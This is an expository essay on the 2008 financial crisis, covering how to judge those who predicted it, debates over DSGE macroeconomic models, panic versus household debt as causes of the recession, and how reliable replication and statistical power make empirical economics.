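Twelve correct predictions mean little unless we know how many people were guessing. If 1,000 commentators who knew nothing each had a 5 percent chance of predicting a crisis in any given year, about 50 of them would have predicted a crisis in the year one came. At that rate, 240 such commentators would be enough to produce about twelve correct predictions.

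Now add 20 people with real skill, who foresee a crisis 60 percent of the time. The same crisis produces about 50 lucky prophets and 12 skilled ones, so four out of five people whom the newspapers celebrate were still just lucky. A second crisis would sort them out better. Only two or three of the lucky ones would be right again, compared with about seven of the skilled ones. (This assumes that people guess afresh each time instead of predicting a crash every year.)

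Harrison may have the best claim to a second success. In 1983 he forecast recessions in the leading industrial economies for 1992, and output fell in Britain and the United States in 1991. It is impressive to come within one year in a forecast made eight years ahead, but two successes are a very small sample.

Bezemer knew the problem, which he calls the "stopped clock syndrome". He answered that lucky guessers would have little theory in common. This argument is weaker than it looks, because he accepted only people who explained how a housing slump would lead to a recession, which is hard to do without talking about debt. He also didn't count the people who reasoned the same way and were wrong. The Levy Economics Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*, an article about his study, treats the twelve as proof that economists can identify bubbles in advance. Proving that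 would require knowing how often users of such models had warned of a crash that never came.

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) found that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. The evidence came from a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. In three years of forecasts of inflation and interest rates, forecasters who had correctly predicted an extreme outcome tended to be the least accurate overall. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when few others did. He credited a visit to a clothing manufacturer that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

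This is probably because people who trust an unusual piece of evidence, such as a busy jeans factory, often make bold forecasts and are usually wrong. But Denrell and Fang studied ordinary inflation and interest rates, not crises, and average accuracy is a poor measure of a crisis forecaster. The result is a good reason not to rely on people who predicted the 2008 crisis to forecast next year's inflation, but a weaker reason to ignore their views on debt.

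*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that judging forecasters only after a disaster can go badly wrong. The paper simulates 10,000 outcomes and three forecasters. The first makes the best possible forecast each time, the second always predicts the long-run average, and the third, the "extremist", adds 2.5 to the best possible forecast, a very large exaggeration on this scale.

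| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster but looks like the best to anyone who checks only the extreme cases. The remedy is to collect every prediction of a crisis and count how many came true. The red-zone study did this for household debt and house prices, and a crisis followed more than a third of its signals. So the reasoning of people like Godley and Baker has good support from data collected without singling them out, even if nobody can show that they were personally skilled.

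### What the mortgage industry knew

Many of the people closest to subprime lending knew what falling house prices would do. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) examined why so many borrowers defaulted in 2007 and 2008 and whether the industry could have known they would. Lenders had taken on riskier loans, but not enough to explain the defaults. The paper found that even the average loan made in 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans made in 2004. The bigger difference was that house prices had stopped rising quickly, and then fell.

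They then read what analysts had written at the time and found that analysts generally understood that a fall in house prices would be disastrous for the subprime market, but thought it unlikely. For example, the blog post *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* reports that Lehman Brothers analysts estimated losses on subprime loans in 2005 for five paths of house prices. Estimated losses were between 1 and 6 percent in the three most favourable cases, 11.1 percent if prices stayed flat for a while, and 17.1 percent in a "meltdown", with prices falling by 5 percent a year.

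These are conditional forecasts, and they were roughly right about the direction and seriousness of the danger. What an investor does with them depends on the probabilities. Suppose that losses are 17.1 percent in a meltdown and 5 percent otherwise. An investor who puts the chance of a meltdown at 5 percent expects to lose

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 17.1 ≈ 5.6 percent,

which is hardly more than in good times. If she puts the chance at 30 percent, she expects to lose 8.6 percent. She could use exactly the same model of defaults in both cases and reach opposite decisions about buying.

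The models had faults too. Gerardi and colleagues found that, even with correct forecasts of house prices, models based on individual loans would have underestimated the rise in foreclosures, though they would still have predicted a large one.

Analysts' reports may not show what people really believed, since an investment bank that sells mortgage securities has little reason to publish alarming odds. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) therefore traced the personal home purchases and sales of mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities between 2004 and 2006. If these managers had known that a crash was coming and sold the securities anyway for the bonuses, they should have sold their own houses or at least put off buying bigger ones.

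On average they did neither, and some groups of them were especially keen to buy. In an earlier draft, Cheng and colleagues also found that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. So some outsiders with relevant knowledge may have judged the market better than people whose job was to package mortgages.

This is good evidence against the idea that Wall Street as a whole knowingly sold rubbish. It doesn't cover the top executives, who made the largest decisions, and it can't show whether the managers' optimism was an honest mistake or whether their pay encouraged it.

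### What officials expected

Officials mostly agreed with the analysts that a serious fall in house prices was unlikely. Bezemer quotes Greenspan telling a congressional committee in February 2005 that he did not expect prices to collapse, and that some reduction would be no particular problem. Bezemer also quotes a 2006 IMF report on the worldwide housing boom, which found little evidence that the likely falls in prices would lead to systemic crises.

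When prices did fall, officials still expected little damage. Business Insider's *Janet Yellen just made a call that could tarnish her legacy* quotes Ben Bernanke telling Congress in 2007 that the effect of subprime problems on the wider economy "seems likely to be contained". Private forecasters were not much more worried. That September, three months before the American recession began, Joel Prakken, chairman of the forecasting firm Macroeconomic Advisers, put the chance of one at less than 50 percent.

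Lehman's analysts had underestimated the chance that house prices would fall, whereas Bernanke already knew about the subprime losses but underestimated how far they would spread through the financial system.

### Misjudged odds and scattered knowledge

These documents are hard to reconcile with simple ignorance. Rajan had explained to central bankers how a panic might overwhelm the banks, and Lehman's analysts had a scenario called "meltdown". The best explanation for house prices is that analysts and managers misjudged how likely a fall was, because this accounts for both the reports and the managers' own house purchases.

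One reason for the misjudgement was probably a shortage of relevant data. Jens Sørensen, the graduate student among Bezemer's twelve, complained in his 2006 thesis that most studies of housing covered only the decades since the 1980s, which were a long credit boom. He used data from as far back as the 1920s and 1930s, and from the 1840s for the Netherlands, and concluded that prices would inevitably fall sharply. Someone who had seen data only from the boom years could sincerely believe that a large fall was very unlikely.

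Bad incentives are a good explanation for why bankers overlooked the risks, but the claim that bankers knew what was coming explains less than people often think. A manager whose bonus depends on selling mortgage securities has little reason to study historical house prices, such as Dutch prices in the 1840s. Rajan's argument doesn't require bad faith, because managers who copy each other can all sincerely feel safe.

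The best explanation for why people underestimated the damage seems to be that different people were watching different parts of the problem. Mortgage analysts knew what falling house prices would do to subprime loans, Godley knew what less borrowing would do to spending, and Rajan and Borio knew that funding could dry up. An official who combined these insights in 2006 would have understood most of how the crisis would unfold. The evidence for this explanation is thinner, because documents show what people wrote about but not why they failed to connect it to other risks. But the explanation is consistent with Rajan's later view that economists had the necessary models and failed to combine them.

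Misjudging the odds does not fully excuse the officials, though, because a precaution as cheap and effective as the one in the bank-funding example would have been worth taking even against a 5 percent risk.

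## Macroeconomic models and the explanation of the 2008 crisis

Before 2008, different people understood different parts of the danger. A model of the whole economy should help combine that knowledge, because whoever builds it has to fit the parts together. But the standard model of the time had no banks, so it could not show how the parts of a banking crisis fit together.

### How the standard model works

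A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model is dynamic because households and firms plan ahead, and stochastic because random events, known as shocks, hit the economy. "General equilibrium" means the economist solves for all prices and quantities together. The approach is partly an answer to Lucas's critique, since it starts from people's decisions instead of past correlations.

*On DSGE Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, 2018) traces the history of these models. In the first versions, from the early 1980s, recessions were an efficient response to changes in technology, and governments that fought them did harm. Money played no role, which was hard to reconcile with the severe recession that occurred when the Fed fought inflation around 1980. Later versions, called New Keynesian, assume that firms change prices and wages only occasionally, so interest rates affect output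 for a while.

The smallest New Keynesian model has three equations:

- Spending: *x* = *x*ᵉ − *s*(*i* − πᵉ) + *d*
- Inflation: π = βπᵉ + κ*x*
- Interest rate: *i* = *a*π + *bx*

Here *x* is output, π is inflation and *i* is the interest rate, all measured as gaps from their normal levels. A small ᵉ marks what people expect for next year. In the first equation, households spend more today if they expect a good year ahead, and less if interest rates are high compared with expected inflation. The term *d* is a shock to spending. In the second, firms raise prices faster if they expect inflation (β is slightly below 1) or if strong demand pushes up their costs. In the third, the central bank raises interest rates when inflation or output is high.

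Suppose that *s* = 1, κ = 0.2, *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, and that a shock lasts one year, so that everyone expects the next year to be normal. The last two equations give *i* = 0.8*x*. Putting this into the first gives

*x* = −0.8*x* + *d*, so *x* = *d*/1.8.

If households suddenly want to spend 9 percent less, output falls by 5 percent and inflation by 1 point, and the central bank cuts interest rates by 4 points. A year later everything is back to normal.

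Central banks use much larger versions of these models. The 2005 version by Christiano, Eichenbaum and Charles Evans also has sticky wages, households that are slow to change their habits, and firms that find it costly to change their investment quickly. They designed it to reproduce what happens after an unexpected change in the Fed's interest rate, when output rises or falls gradually and inflation moves only a little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that pattern from American data for 1951 to 2008, then repeated the estimate with 700 combinations of starting date and statistical settings, and the pattern mostly held up. Reproducing it is a real achievement, though it concerns the effect of interest rates in fairly ordinary times.

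### Why such a model cannot produce a banking crisis

The three equations describe the decisions of a single household that represents everyone. In *Where modern macroeconomics went wrong*, Stiglitz (2018) asks, "Who is supposed to lend to whom?" Any money the household owes is owed to itself, so the debt cancels out, and the household can't default or start a run on a bank. Some larger models separate firms from households, but Stiglitz points out that the trouble in 2008 came from some households borrowing from others.

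More data would not have helped, because data can change the estimates of *s* or κ and the sizes of the shocks but can't add banks to equations that don't include them. If a panic had pushed output 5 percent below normal in some year, an economist could fit the example to that year perfectly by setting *d* = −9. The cause of the slump in the model would then be that households suddenly wanted to spend 9 percent less, and the panic would not appear at all.

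The example is also linear, meaning that a shock half as large has half the effect. Before 2008 economists usually solved the large models with linear approximations too, partly because computers could not handle anything else. Bank runs aren't linear, as Christiano and colleagues show with an example based on a 2015 model by Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki. A group of "shadow banks", firms that take short-term loans and make long-term ones without deposit insurance, owns assets worth 120 and owes 100. If every lender refused to renew its loans, the firms would have to sell their assets at very low prices, but they would still raise more than 100. The lenders would be repaid in full, so they have no reason to run.

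Then house prices fall, and the assets are worth 110. The firms are still solvent, but a forced sale would now raise only 95. A lender who expects the others to refuse should refuse as well. A fall of about 8 percent in asset values has made a run possible, and whether it happens depends on what lenders expect each other to do.

### The critics

In *How Did Economists Get It So Wrong?*, Krugman (2009) called the failure to predict the crisis the least of the field's problems. He thought it was worse that economists could not see that a market economy might fail catastrophically. He blamed their taste for elegant theory, writing that they "mistook beauty, clad in impressive-looking mathematics, for truth". He cited Lucas, who told the American Economic Association in 2003 that economists had solved the central problem of preventing depressions.

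Krugman explains recessions with the story of a baby-sitting club of about 150 couples, who paid each other in coupons. Most couples wanted to save up more coupons than they had, so few went out, and the others could not find any baby-sitting to do. The club was in a recession although everyone was willing to work. Economists of what he calls the "freshwater" school say this cannot last, because each coupon would buy more baby-sitting until couples started going out again. A New Keynesian model allows for such a slump because prices adjust slowly. The story therefore works much better as a criticism of the freshwater school. Krugman criticizes New Keynesians because most of them also believed investors were rational and markets generally right.

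*Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics* (Helbing and Balietti, 2010) reports that more than 2,000 scientists signed a declaration made up of Krugman's words. Colander and his colleagues thought the standard models left out crises by design. They added that economists had failed to warn the public about the models' limits, and proposed an ethical code requiring such warnings.

Stiglitz, another Nobel laureate, has the most detailed objections. He compares defenders who say DSGE models were never meant for a once-in-a-century crisis to a doctor who tells a seriously ill patient that he only treats colds. Kohn had argued at Jackson Hole that spreading risk makes the financial system safer, and Stiglitz thinks the models misled officials on this point. Spreading a loss over many banks helps if each can absorb its share, but a loss large enough to bankrupt them spreads further through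 the links between banks. Stiglitz compares spreading such a loss to taking 100 Ebola patients who arrive in New York and sending two to each state.

Paul Romer, a theorist of economic growth, attacked the way macroeconomists use data. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, quotes his charge that the field had gone backwards for more than three decades. Romer thought its "identification" was no more credible than in the early 1970s, but harder to challenge because it was more opaque. He also complained that the models explain recessions with "imaginary causal forces".

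Identification means working out from data which of several possible causes was at work. In the earlier example output was 5 percent below normal, inflation 1 point low and the interest rate 4 points low. A shock of −9 explains these figures if *s* = 1. But if *s* = 0.5, so that households respond only half as much to interest rates, a shock of −7 explains them exactly as well:

−5 = −0.5 × (−4) − 7.

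The two versions imply different policies, because an extra one-point cut in interest rates would directly raise spending by 1 percent in the first and by half a percent in the second. These figures don't show which version is right.

Christiano and colleagues agree that many different models fit the same national figures. They propose using other evidence as well, such as records of how often shops change their prices. This helps a great deal where such records exist, but it helps less with the shocks, as two of the studies they discuss show. In the first, shocks to the technology for producing new capital accounted for about 50 percent of the ups and downs of American output. In the second, which added financial data, including share prices, they accounted for only 13 percent, while changes in how risky individual firms were accounted for 60 percent. The second study is probably closer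 to the truth, because a drop in the supply of capital should make share prices rise, and they usually fall in recessions. Even so, a "risk shock" is largely a name for whatever makes lenders nervous, which is close to Romer's complaint.

Mainly Macro's *Paul Romer on macroeconomics* (2016) calls Romer's attack unfair and in places wrong, but grants that modern macroeconomics is extremely vulnerable on some of the issues he raises, starting with its treatment of data.

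### The defence

John Cochrane, then at the University of Chicago, answered Krugman within two weeks. In his view, macroeconomists had already spent thirty years adding flaws and frictions to their models and comparing the results with data, as Krugman asked. In *How did Paul Krugman get it so Wrong?*, Cochrane (2009) lists economists who had worked on bank runs for a generation, including Douglas Diamond, who published a model of bank runs with Philip Dybvig in 1983. Cochrane thinks the field needs more mathematics because frictions are hard to model with the existing tools.

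Cochrane denies that modern models guided policy. He writes that officials in Washington mostly added up consumer, investment and government demand, as Keynesians had done for decades. Stiglitz, by contrast, thinks key policymakers were reasoning within a DSGE framework when they expected little damage from subprime losses. Evidence from the Fed partly supports Cochrane. The reassuring simulations that Mishkin presented in 2007 came from FRB/US, a large, older-style model, so replacing the DSGE approach would not have prevented that mistake.

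Christiano and colleagues called people who dislike DSGE models "dilettantes" in a draft of their defence of the models, which is quoted in Noahpinion's *The cackling cartoon villain defense of* (2017). They removed the insult from the published version but kept their argument that anyone who advises on a large policy change needs a model to weigh its effects against each other, because economists can't experiment on whole countries. They also argue that an explicit model is easier to criticise than an adviser's intuition.

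In "On DSGE Models" (2018), Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt admit that dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models gave no sign of the growing danger before the 2008 crisis. They attribute this to the whole profession's failure to notice how large and indebted the shadow banks had become. But they reject Joseph Stiglitz's claim that the models before 2008 left out credit problems. In 1999 Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist published a well-known model in which falling asset prices make it more expensive for firms to borrow, so they invest less and asset prices fall further. A 2005 model by Matteo Iacoviello tied borrowing to the value of houses.

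The main policy models mostly left this work out, for two reasons. First, American and European recessions since the Second World War had not seemed closely tied to finance. The share-price crash of 1987 and the end of the technology bubble in 2001, for example, did little damage to output. Second, when economists added credit problems to a model, the results hardly changed. Even in the 1999 model, the feedback from asset prices made only a modest difference.

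This plausibly explains how careful people reached the wrong conclusion, but it is a weak defence. Data from decades without a large panic can't show how much damage a panic would do. The mortgage analysts who relied on data from the boom years made a very similar mistake. Both the 1930s and Japan in the 1990s gave economists reason to doubt that finance was unimportant. So the research existed, as Cochrane and Christiano say, but the critics are right about the models that central banks chose to use.

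### Testing the models, and a rival

Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak asked in 2010 how useful DSGE forecasts were to central banks. They worked out what a leading DSGE model would have forecast in the years before the crisis, using only the data available at the time, and compared these forecasts with those of the Fed's staff and a statistical model. The DSGE model did about as well as the others, but all of them forecast inflation and growth very poorly.

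They doubt that this counts against the model. If a central bank cuts interest rates whenever it sees a slump coming, the only slumps left in the data are the ones it did not foresee. Even a perfect model would then forecast poorly in calm years, and so would a bad one. The argument is sound, but it means decades of calm gave economists very little evidence for preferring the DSGE model.

Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide ran a harder test in 2015. They took a DSGE model with credit frictions, built entirely from parts that existed before the crisis, and estimated it on data up to the third quarter of 2008. They then added the fourth quarter's jump in financial stress. The model predicted a sharp fall in output and only a modest fall in inflation, which is roughly what happened. The inflation result is more impressive, because many economists had thought such a deep slump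 should have caused prices to fall.

This was a conditional forecast, and Lehman Brothers had already failed by then. But it addresses the second failure of 2008, when economists underestimated the damage from a crisis they could see. A model they could have built in 2007 would have done much better. However, the researchers picked this model years later, when they already knew that credit had mattered. In another study, Del Negro, Raiden Hasegawa and Schorfheide found that adding credit frictions improved forecasts during financial trouble and made them worse in calm times. A central bank that chose a model based on its record in the calm years would therefore have picked the wrong one for 2008.

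Christiano and colleagues also report a test of the New York Fed's DSGE model, which includes credit frictions, based on forecasts it made in real time after the crisis. The model forecast growth and inflation about as accurately as private forecasters did, and it predicted the slow recovery better than Fed policymakers did.

Some critics want a different kind of model. Bouchaud quotes Jean-Claude Trichet, who ran the European Central Bank during the crisis, as saying that policymakers "felt abandoned by conventional tools". Bouchaud would replace the single household with an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many people, firms and banks that follow simple rules and react to each other. The simulated economy need not settle into equilibrium, and it can have booms and crises without any outside shock.

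For a long time the weakness of agent-based models was that they could produce almost any behaviour, and few people tested their forecasts. In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and three colleagues addressed this with a model of Austria that contains millions of simulated people and firms, based on census data and national accounts. In out-of-sample tests, it forecast output and other national figures about as well as a DSGE model and standard statistical models. This shows that agent-based models are serious competitors, but not that they would have warned of 2008, because forecasting Austrian output a few quarters ahead is a different task.

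### What has changed in the models

Economists have since built models in which bank runs can happen. In Gertler and Kiyotaki's model, a run becomes more likely as the losses lenders would suffer in it increase. Christiano and colleagues hope that such models will eventually estimate the probability of a crisis better than historical data can, because crises are rare and the models can also use data from calm years. This will work only if the models describe runs correctly, and data from calm years provide little evidence of that. Christiano and colleagues call the models "still in their infancy" and note that they implausibly assume everyone knows what can happen in a crisis and how likely it is. The red-zone estimates are cruder, but they are based on 50 actual crises.

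Modellers also had to allow for interest rates that can't fall much below zero. In the earlier example, the central bank wanted to cut rates by 4 points. If it can cut by only 2, output falls by 7 percent instead of 5. This limit also makes government spending more powerful. Normally, extra spending worth 1 percent of output raises output by only 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56 percent, because the central bank responds by raising interest rates. When rates are stuck, output rises by the full 1 percent. In the larger models, the increase can be well above 1 percent, because people also come to expect more inflation, which makes borrowing cheaper in real terms.

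A larger change is that many new models include households with different incomes and savings. One reason was that the spending equation produced a result hardly anyone believes. In that equation, today's spending depends on next year's, which depends on the year after that, and so on. A promise to cut interest rates by one point for a year, five years from now, therefore raises spending today as much as an immediate cut would. But families who live from payday to payday and can't borrow more can't increase their spending in response to such a promise.

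When a model includes families short of cash, promises about future policy have less effect and government payments have more. A single household with perfect foresight saves a tax cut because it expects to repay the money through higher taxes later, while a family short of cash spends it. Ordinary interest-rate cuts also work differently. In a 2018 model by Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante, a cut directly affects only a few households, and most of the effect comes later, as the extra spending raises other people's incomes. *Fiscal and Monetary Policy with Heterogeneous Agents*, by Adrien Auclert, Matthew Rognlie and Ludwig Straub, reviewed this work in 2025.

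Greater realism has not brought better forecasts so far. In 2023 researchers at the New York Fed and elsewhere tested a leading model with unequal households against the single-household model that Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters had published in 2007. The newer model was clearly worse at forecasting output and related variables, including consumption, which it was designed to explain better. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), Moll himself argued that these models assume households have far too much foresight. To predict prices correctly, each household would have to forecast how wealth is distributed among all the others.

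Central banks have mostly kept the DSGE approach. Buchner (2026), who wants the approach replaced, describes DSGE models in *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science* as the type that central banks and policy advisers mostly use. Christiano and colleagues take this use as a sign that the models pass a market test. This is weak evidence, because before 2008 central banks also relied on models that left out banks.

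### Panic or household debt

Economists still disagree about how much of the recession came from the panic and how much from household debt.

Atif Mian and Amir Sufi support the household-debt explanation of the slump by comparing American counties. Restaurants and shops depend on local customers, so if indebted families caused the slump by spending less, these businesses should have cut the most jobs where families had lost the most housing wealth. Factories sell to the whole country, so they should have cut jobs about equally everywhere. Mian and Sufi found this pattern for 2007 to 2009. In a 2012 working paper, they estimated that the fall in household demand explained almost 4 million lost jobs, or 65 percent of the total in their data. In a study with Kamalesh Rao, they found that families cut spending by 5 to 7 cents for each dollar of housing wealth they lost, and by more in poor and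 heavily indebted areas.

The case for the panic as an explanation of the crisis starts with Bernanke's finding that measures of the panic forecast the economy far better than measures of the troubles in housing. Measures of short-term funding and non-mortgage credit were the most useful, while measures of bank solvency did much worse. Bernanke accepts that household debt helped start the downturn and slow the recovery.

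Lenders may have panicked partly because they could see a deep recession coming, so the fact that the panic predicted the recession doesn't prove that it caused it. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich addressed this problem in 2014 by comparing firms that had borrowed from different banks before the crisis. After Lehman failed, firms whose usual banks were in worse shape found it harder to get loans and cut more jobs. He estimated that the loss of credit explained between a third and a half of the jobs lost at small and medium-sized firms in his sample in the following year.

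These percentages aren't directly comparable to the 65 percent, because they cover different firms and periods. Comparing counties also can't identify the cause of job losses that the counties share. Suppose a county with heavy mortgage debt loses 7 percent of its jobs and a county with little debt loses 3 percent. The 4-point difference is good evidence of the effect of debt, but the 3 percent that both counties lost could come from a nationwide panic or from factories that lost customers in the indebted county. To get from counties to a national total, Mian and Sufi had to assume how a drop in demand for local services translates into a drop in demand for factory goods.

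Gertler and Gilchrist tried to weigh the two explanations in *What Happened* (2018), using both regional data and national data over time. They found that household debt was a major reason some regions lost more jobs than others, but that the disruption in banking was central to the fall in national employment. This pattern fits a nationwide panic on top of local debt problems. Gertler and Gilchrist are not neutral, because they built the 1999 credit model with Bernanke, but their result explains why both sides could find strong evidence.

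The timing also suggests that the panic and household debt explain different phases of high unemployment. American unemployment had risen from 5 to about 6 percent by August 2008, before Lehman failed, and it reached 10 percent in October 2009, so most of the rise came after the worst of the panic. But unemployment then stayed at or above 8 percent until the late summer of 2012, long after the panic had ended, and household debt is a more natural explanation for this persistence.

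What a government should do in the next crisis depends on how much the panic and household debt each mattered in this one. If the panic caused most of the damage, the priority is to rescue lenders quickly, as Bernanke did. Mian and Sufi think the American government did too little to reduce what families owed on their mortgages. A government can do both, but the two policies compete for money and political support, and the evidence is not yet precise enough to determine how to divide its efforts.

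## Studies of cause and effect, and how reliable they are

Mian and Sufi's comparison of counties uses a method that has spread through economics since about 1990. An economist looks for a policy or event that affected some people but not others who were very similar, and compares the two groups. Much of what economists now tell governments about schools, wages and trade comes from such studies. Mistakes in these studies are harder to notice than mistakes in forecasts because no later event exposes them, so somebody has to go back and check the work.

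### Why economists turned to experiments

In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer complained that hardly anyone in his field took anyone else's data analysis seriously. Researchers could try dozens of versions of an equation and publish the one they liked. In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010), Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied that economists' data analysis had become much more believable, mainly because they had learned to choose better comparisons.

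If schools put struggling pupils in small classes, for example, pupils in those classes may have lower test scores even if small classes help. An economist can adjust for family income and earlier marks, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning participants to groups by chance. In the 1980s Tennessee randomly assigned more than 11,000 young children to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils or ordinary ones of 22 to 25. Any differences between the groups beforehand could only be due to chance, and the children in small classes scored higher on tests.

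In a natural experiment, a rule or an accident replaces the lottery. Israeli schools capped classes at 40 pupils, so a school with 40 children in a grade could teach them in one class, while a school with 41 had to split them into classes of 20 and 21. Whether a school gets 40 or 41 children is mostly luck. In 1999 Angrist and Victor Lavy used this rule to compare schools and also found that smaller classes raised scores.

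These studies need little theory, and a sceptic can check their main assumption. It is much easier to check whether families at schools with 41 children differ from families at schools with 40 than whether a "risk shock" caused a recession. The Nobel committee rewarded pioneers of randomised trials in 2019 and of natural experiments in 2021.

### Checking published results

Other economists can check a published result in three ways. They can rerun the original code on the original data to see whether they get the same numbers (reproducibility), analyse the same data in other reasonable ways (robustness), or look for the same effect in new data (replication).

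In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) carried out the first two checks on 110 papers from leading journals, 79 of them in economics. Independent teams reproduced the published numbers about 85 percent of the time. In the other cases, some of the data or code was missing, or the code failed or gave different numbers.

The teams then varied the analysis and counted how many statistically significant results survived, meaning that they stayed significant and pointed in the same direction. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. The table gives the figures for economics.

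| What the team changed | Significant results that survived | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure the outcome | 45% | 96 |
| Which people or places to include | 63% | 902 |
| The method of estimation | 73% | 262 |
| Which background differences to adjust for | 77% | 856 |
| Added or substituted new data | 87% | 368 |
| All changes | 71% | 2,368 |

A result that loses statistical significance in a new analysis isn't necessarily wrong, because a small change can leave a barely significant estimate just short of significance while hardly affecting its size. Across both fields, the median effect in the new analyses was 99 percent as large as the published one. The low figure for changing the outcome measure is more worrying, since researchers often have several plausible measures to choose from, but it comes from only 96 results.

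The sample may make economics look more reliable than it is. All the journals in it require authors to share their data, which many other journals don't. Most teams also chose their own paper from a shortlist, and very few chose one because they doubted it. Teams with more coding experience found fewer robust results, so the 71 percent might have been lower if more of the teams had been experienced. The teams also found coding errors in 26 percent of the economics papers, and probably missed some because many authors had not shared their raw data. Not every error changed a paper's conclusions, but some were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations.

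New data are usually a harder test. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They succeeded for 49 percent of the papers overall and for 42.5 percent in economics and finance, or 10.2 of 24 papers. The count is fractional because some papers had several findings, only some of which replicated. Effects were also smaller in the replications, with the median correlation in economics and finance falling from 0.28 to 0.13.

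Because the sample has only 24 papers, the true replication rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 62 percent. The sample also excludes papers that nobody was available to replicate or that would have cost too much to repeat. The 87 percent in the table is higher partly because "new data" there could mean just adding recent years of the same survey.

Laboratory experiments have done somewhat better. In 2016 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 of them from leading economics journals and found a significant effect in the same direction as the original for 11, or 61 percent. Replication Index's *Credibility in Economics* also cites this figure. The success rate across these experiments and the 24 papers is about half, though 42 attempts is a small number for a whole field.

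### Low power and exaggerated effects

These failures occur partly because many studies are too small. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

Suppose a training programme raises earnings by $1,000 a year, and the study's standard error, the typical size of its random error, is also $1,000. An estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means $1,960. The chance of getting an estimate that high is about 17 percent. So the study will probably miss the effect, and any significant positive estimate will be at least nearly double the true figure. The average significant estimate would be about $2,500.

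Journals prefer statistically significant results, so published effects tend to be too large even if every researcher is honest. In *The Power of Bias in Economics Research*, Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2017) looked for this pattern in about 64,000 estimates from 159 areas of economics. They used the average of the most precise estimates in each area as their best guess at the true effect. By that standard, median statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) was 18 percent or less, and nearly 80 percent of reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two.

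In 2024, Zohid Askarov and three colleagues, including two from the earlier team, reported an even lower median power of 7 percent in 31 leading journals. They also calculated that 56 percent of the significant results were significant only because of some kind of selection, such as researchers trying several analyses and reporting the best one. They concluded that a significant result in these journals is about as likely to mislead as not, though evidence from experiments was notably better. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted their summary in *Department of Uh-Oh, economic research edition*.

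Both teams assume that studies in the same area are measuring roughly the same effect. If training works very well in one city and not at all in another, a small study in the first city could have a good chance of finding the effect. But the calculation would give it low power because the average effect is small. The study's estimate would also look exaggerated, even if it was right about that city. Low power is surely common in economics, but the figures of 18 and 7 percent depend heavily on this assumption.

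### How low power and decent replication can both be true

Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of research, reanalysed the data that Askarov and his colleagues collected and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. It estimates that 69 percent of the significant results would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies, and that at most about 14 percent are false discoveries, meaning significant results where there is no effect.

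These estimates are compatible with a median power of 7 percent because power varies so much between studies. Imagine 100 studies, of which 75 have a 7 percent chance of a significant result and 25 have an 85 percent chance. The median is 7 percent, but the average is 26.5 percent. The weak studies produce about 5 significant results and the strong ones produce about 21. If researchers repeat just the significant studies, the expected success rate is

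(5.25 × 0.07 + 21.25 × 0.85) / 26.5 ≈ 70 percent.

Most of the significant results come from studies with high statistical power, so they replicate far more often than the median power would suggest. In the real data, average power was about 27 percent, but 51 percent of the reported estimates were significant. Both analyses therefore imply that a good deal of selection must have taken place.

The limit of 14 percent follows from the 27 percent. Suppose researchers run 100 tests and get 27 significant results before any selection. A test of something that has no effect comes out significant 5 percent of the time. The number of false discoveries is highest if real effects are always detected, because the remaining tests must then all be of things that have no effect. With *N* tests of this kind,

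0.05*N* + (100 − *N*) = 27, so *N* ≈ 77.

These 77 tests produce about 4 false discoveries, or 14 percent of the 27 significant results.

Kevin Lang, a labour economist, is much more pessimistic. His *How Credible is the Credibility Revolution?* (2023) examined studies in leading journals that use randomised trials, natural experiments and similar methods. Excluding results more than 10 standard errors from zero, he estimates that 41 percent of the statistically significant results are false discoveries, rising to 65 percent for those that are only just significant. He thinks a reader who wants to be 95 percent sure that an effect exists should look for an estimate about 5.5 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 1.96.

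Lang uses a coin to show why statistical significance alone proves little. Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads, and 18 tosses give 13 heads and 5 tails. A fair coin produces 13 or more heads slightly less than 5 percent of the time, so a standard test rejects the idea that the coin is fair. But a coin with two heads can't produce tails, so this one must be fair. A significant result is therefore good evidence for an effect only if the effect would have made that result more likely. How plausible the effect was beforehand also matters.

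Lang's false discovery rate of 41 percent and Replication Index's 14 percent can't both be right for the same set of studies. By the formula above, a rate of 41 percent would mean that only about 11 percent of tests were significant before selection, not 27 percent. The two analyses cover different studies, which may explain part of the gap. Both also have to guess at results that nobody published. Lang, for example, assumes that the strength of real effects follows a particular mathematical curve.

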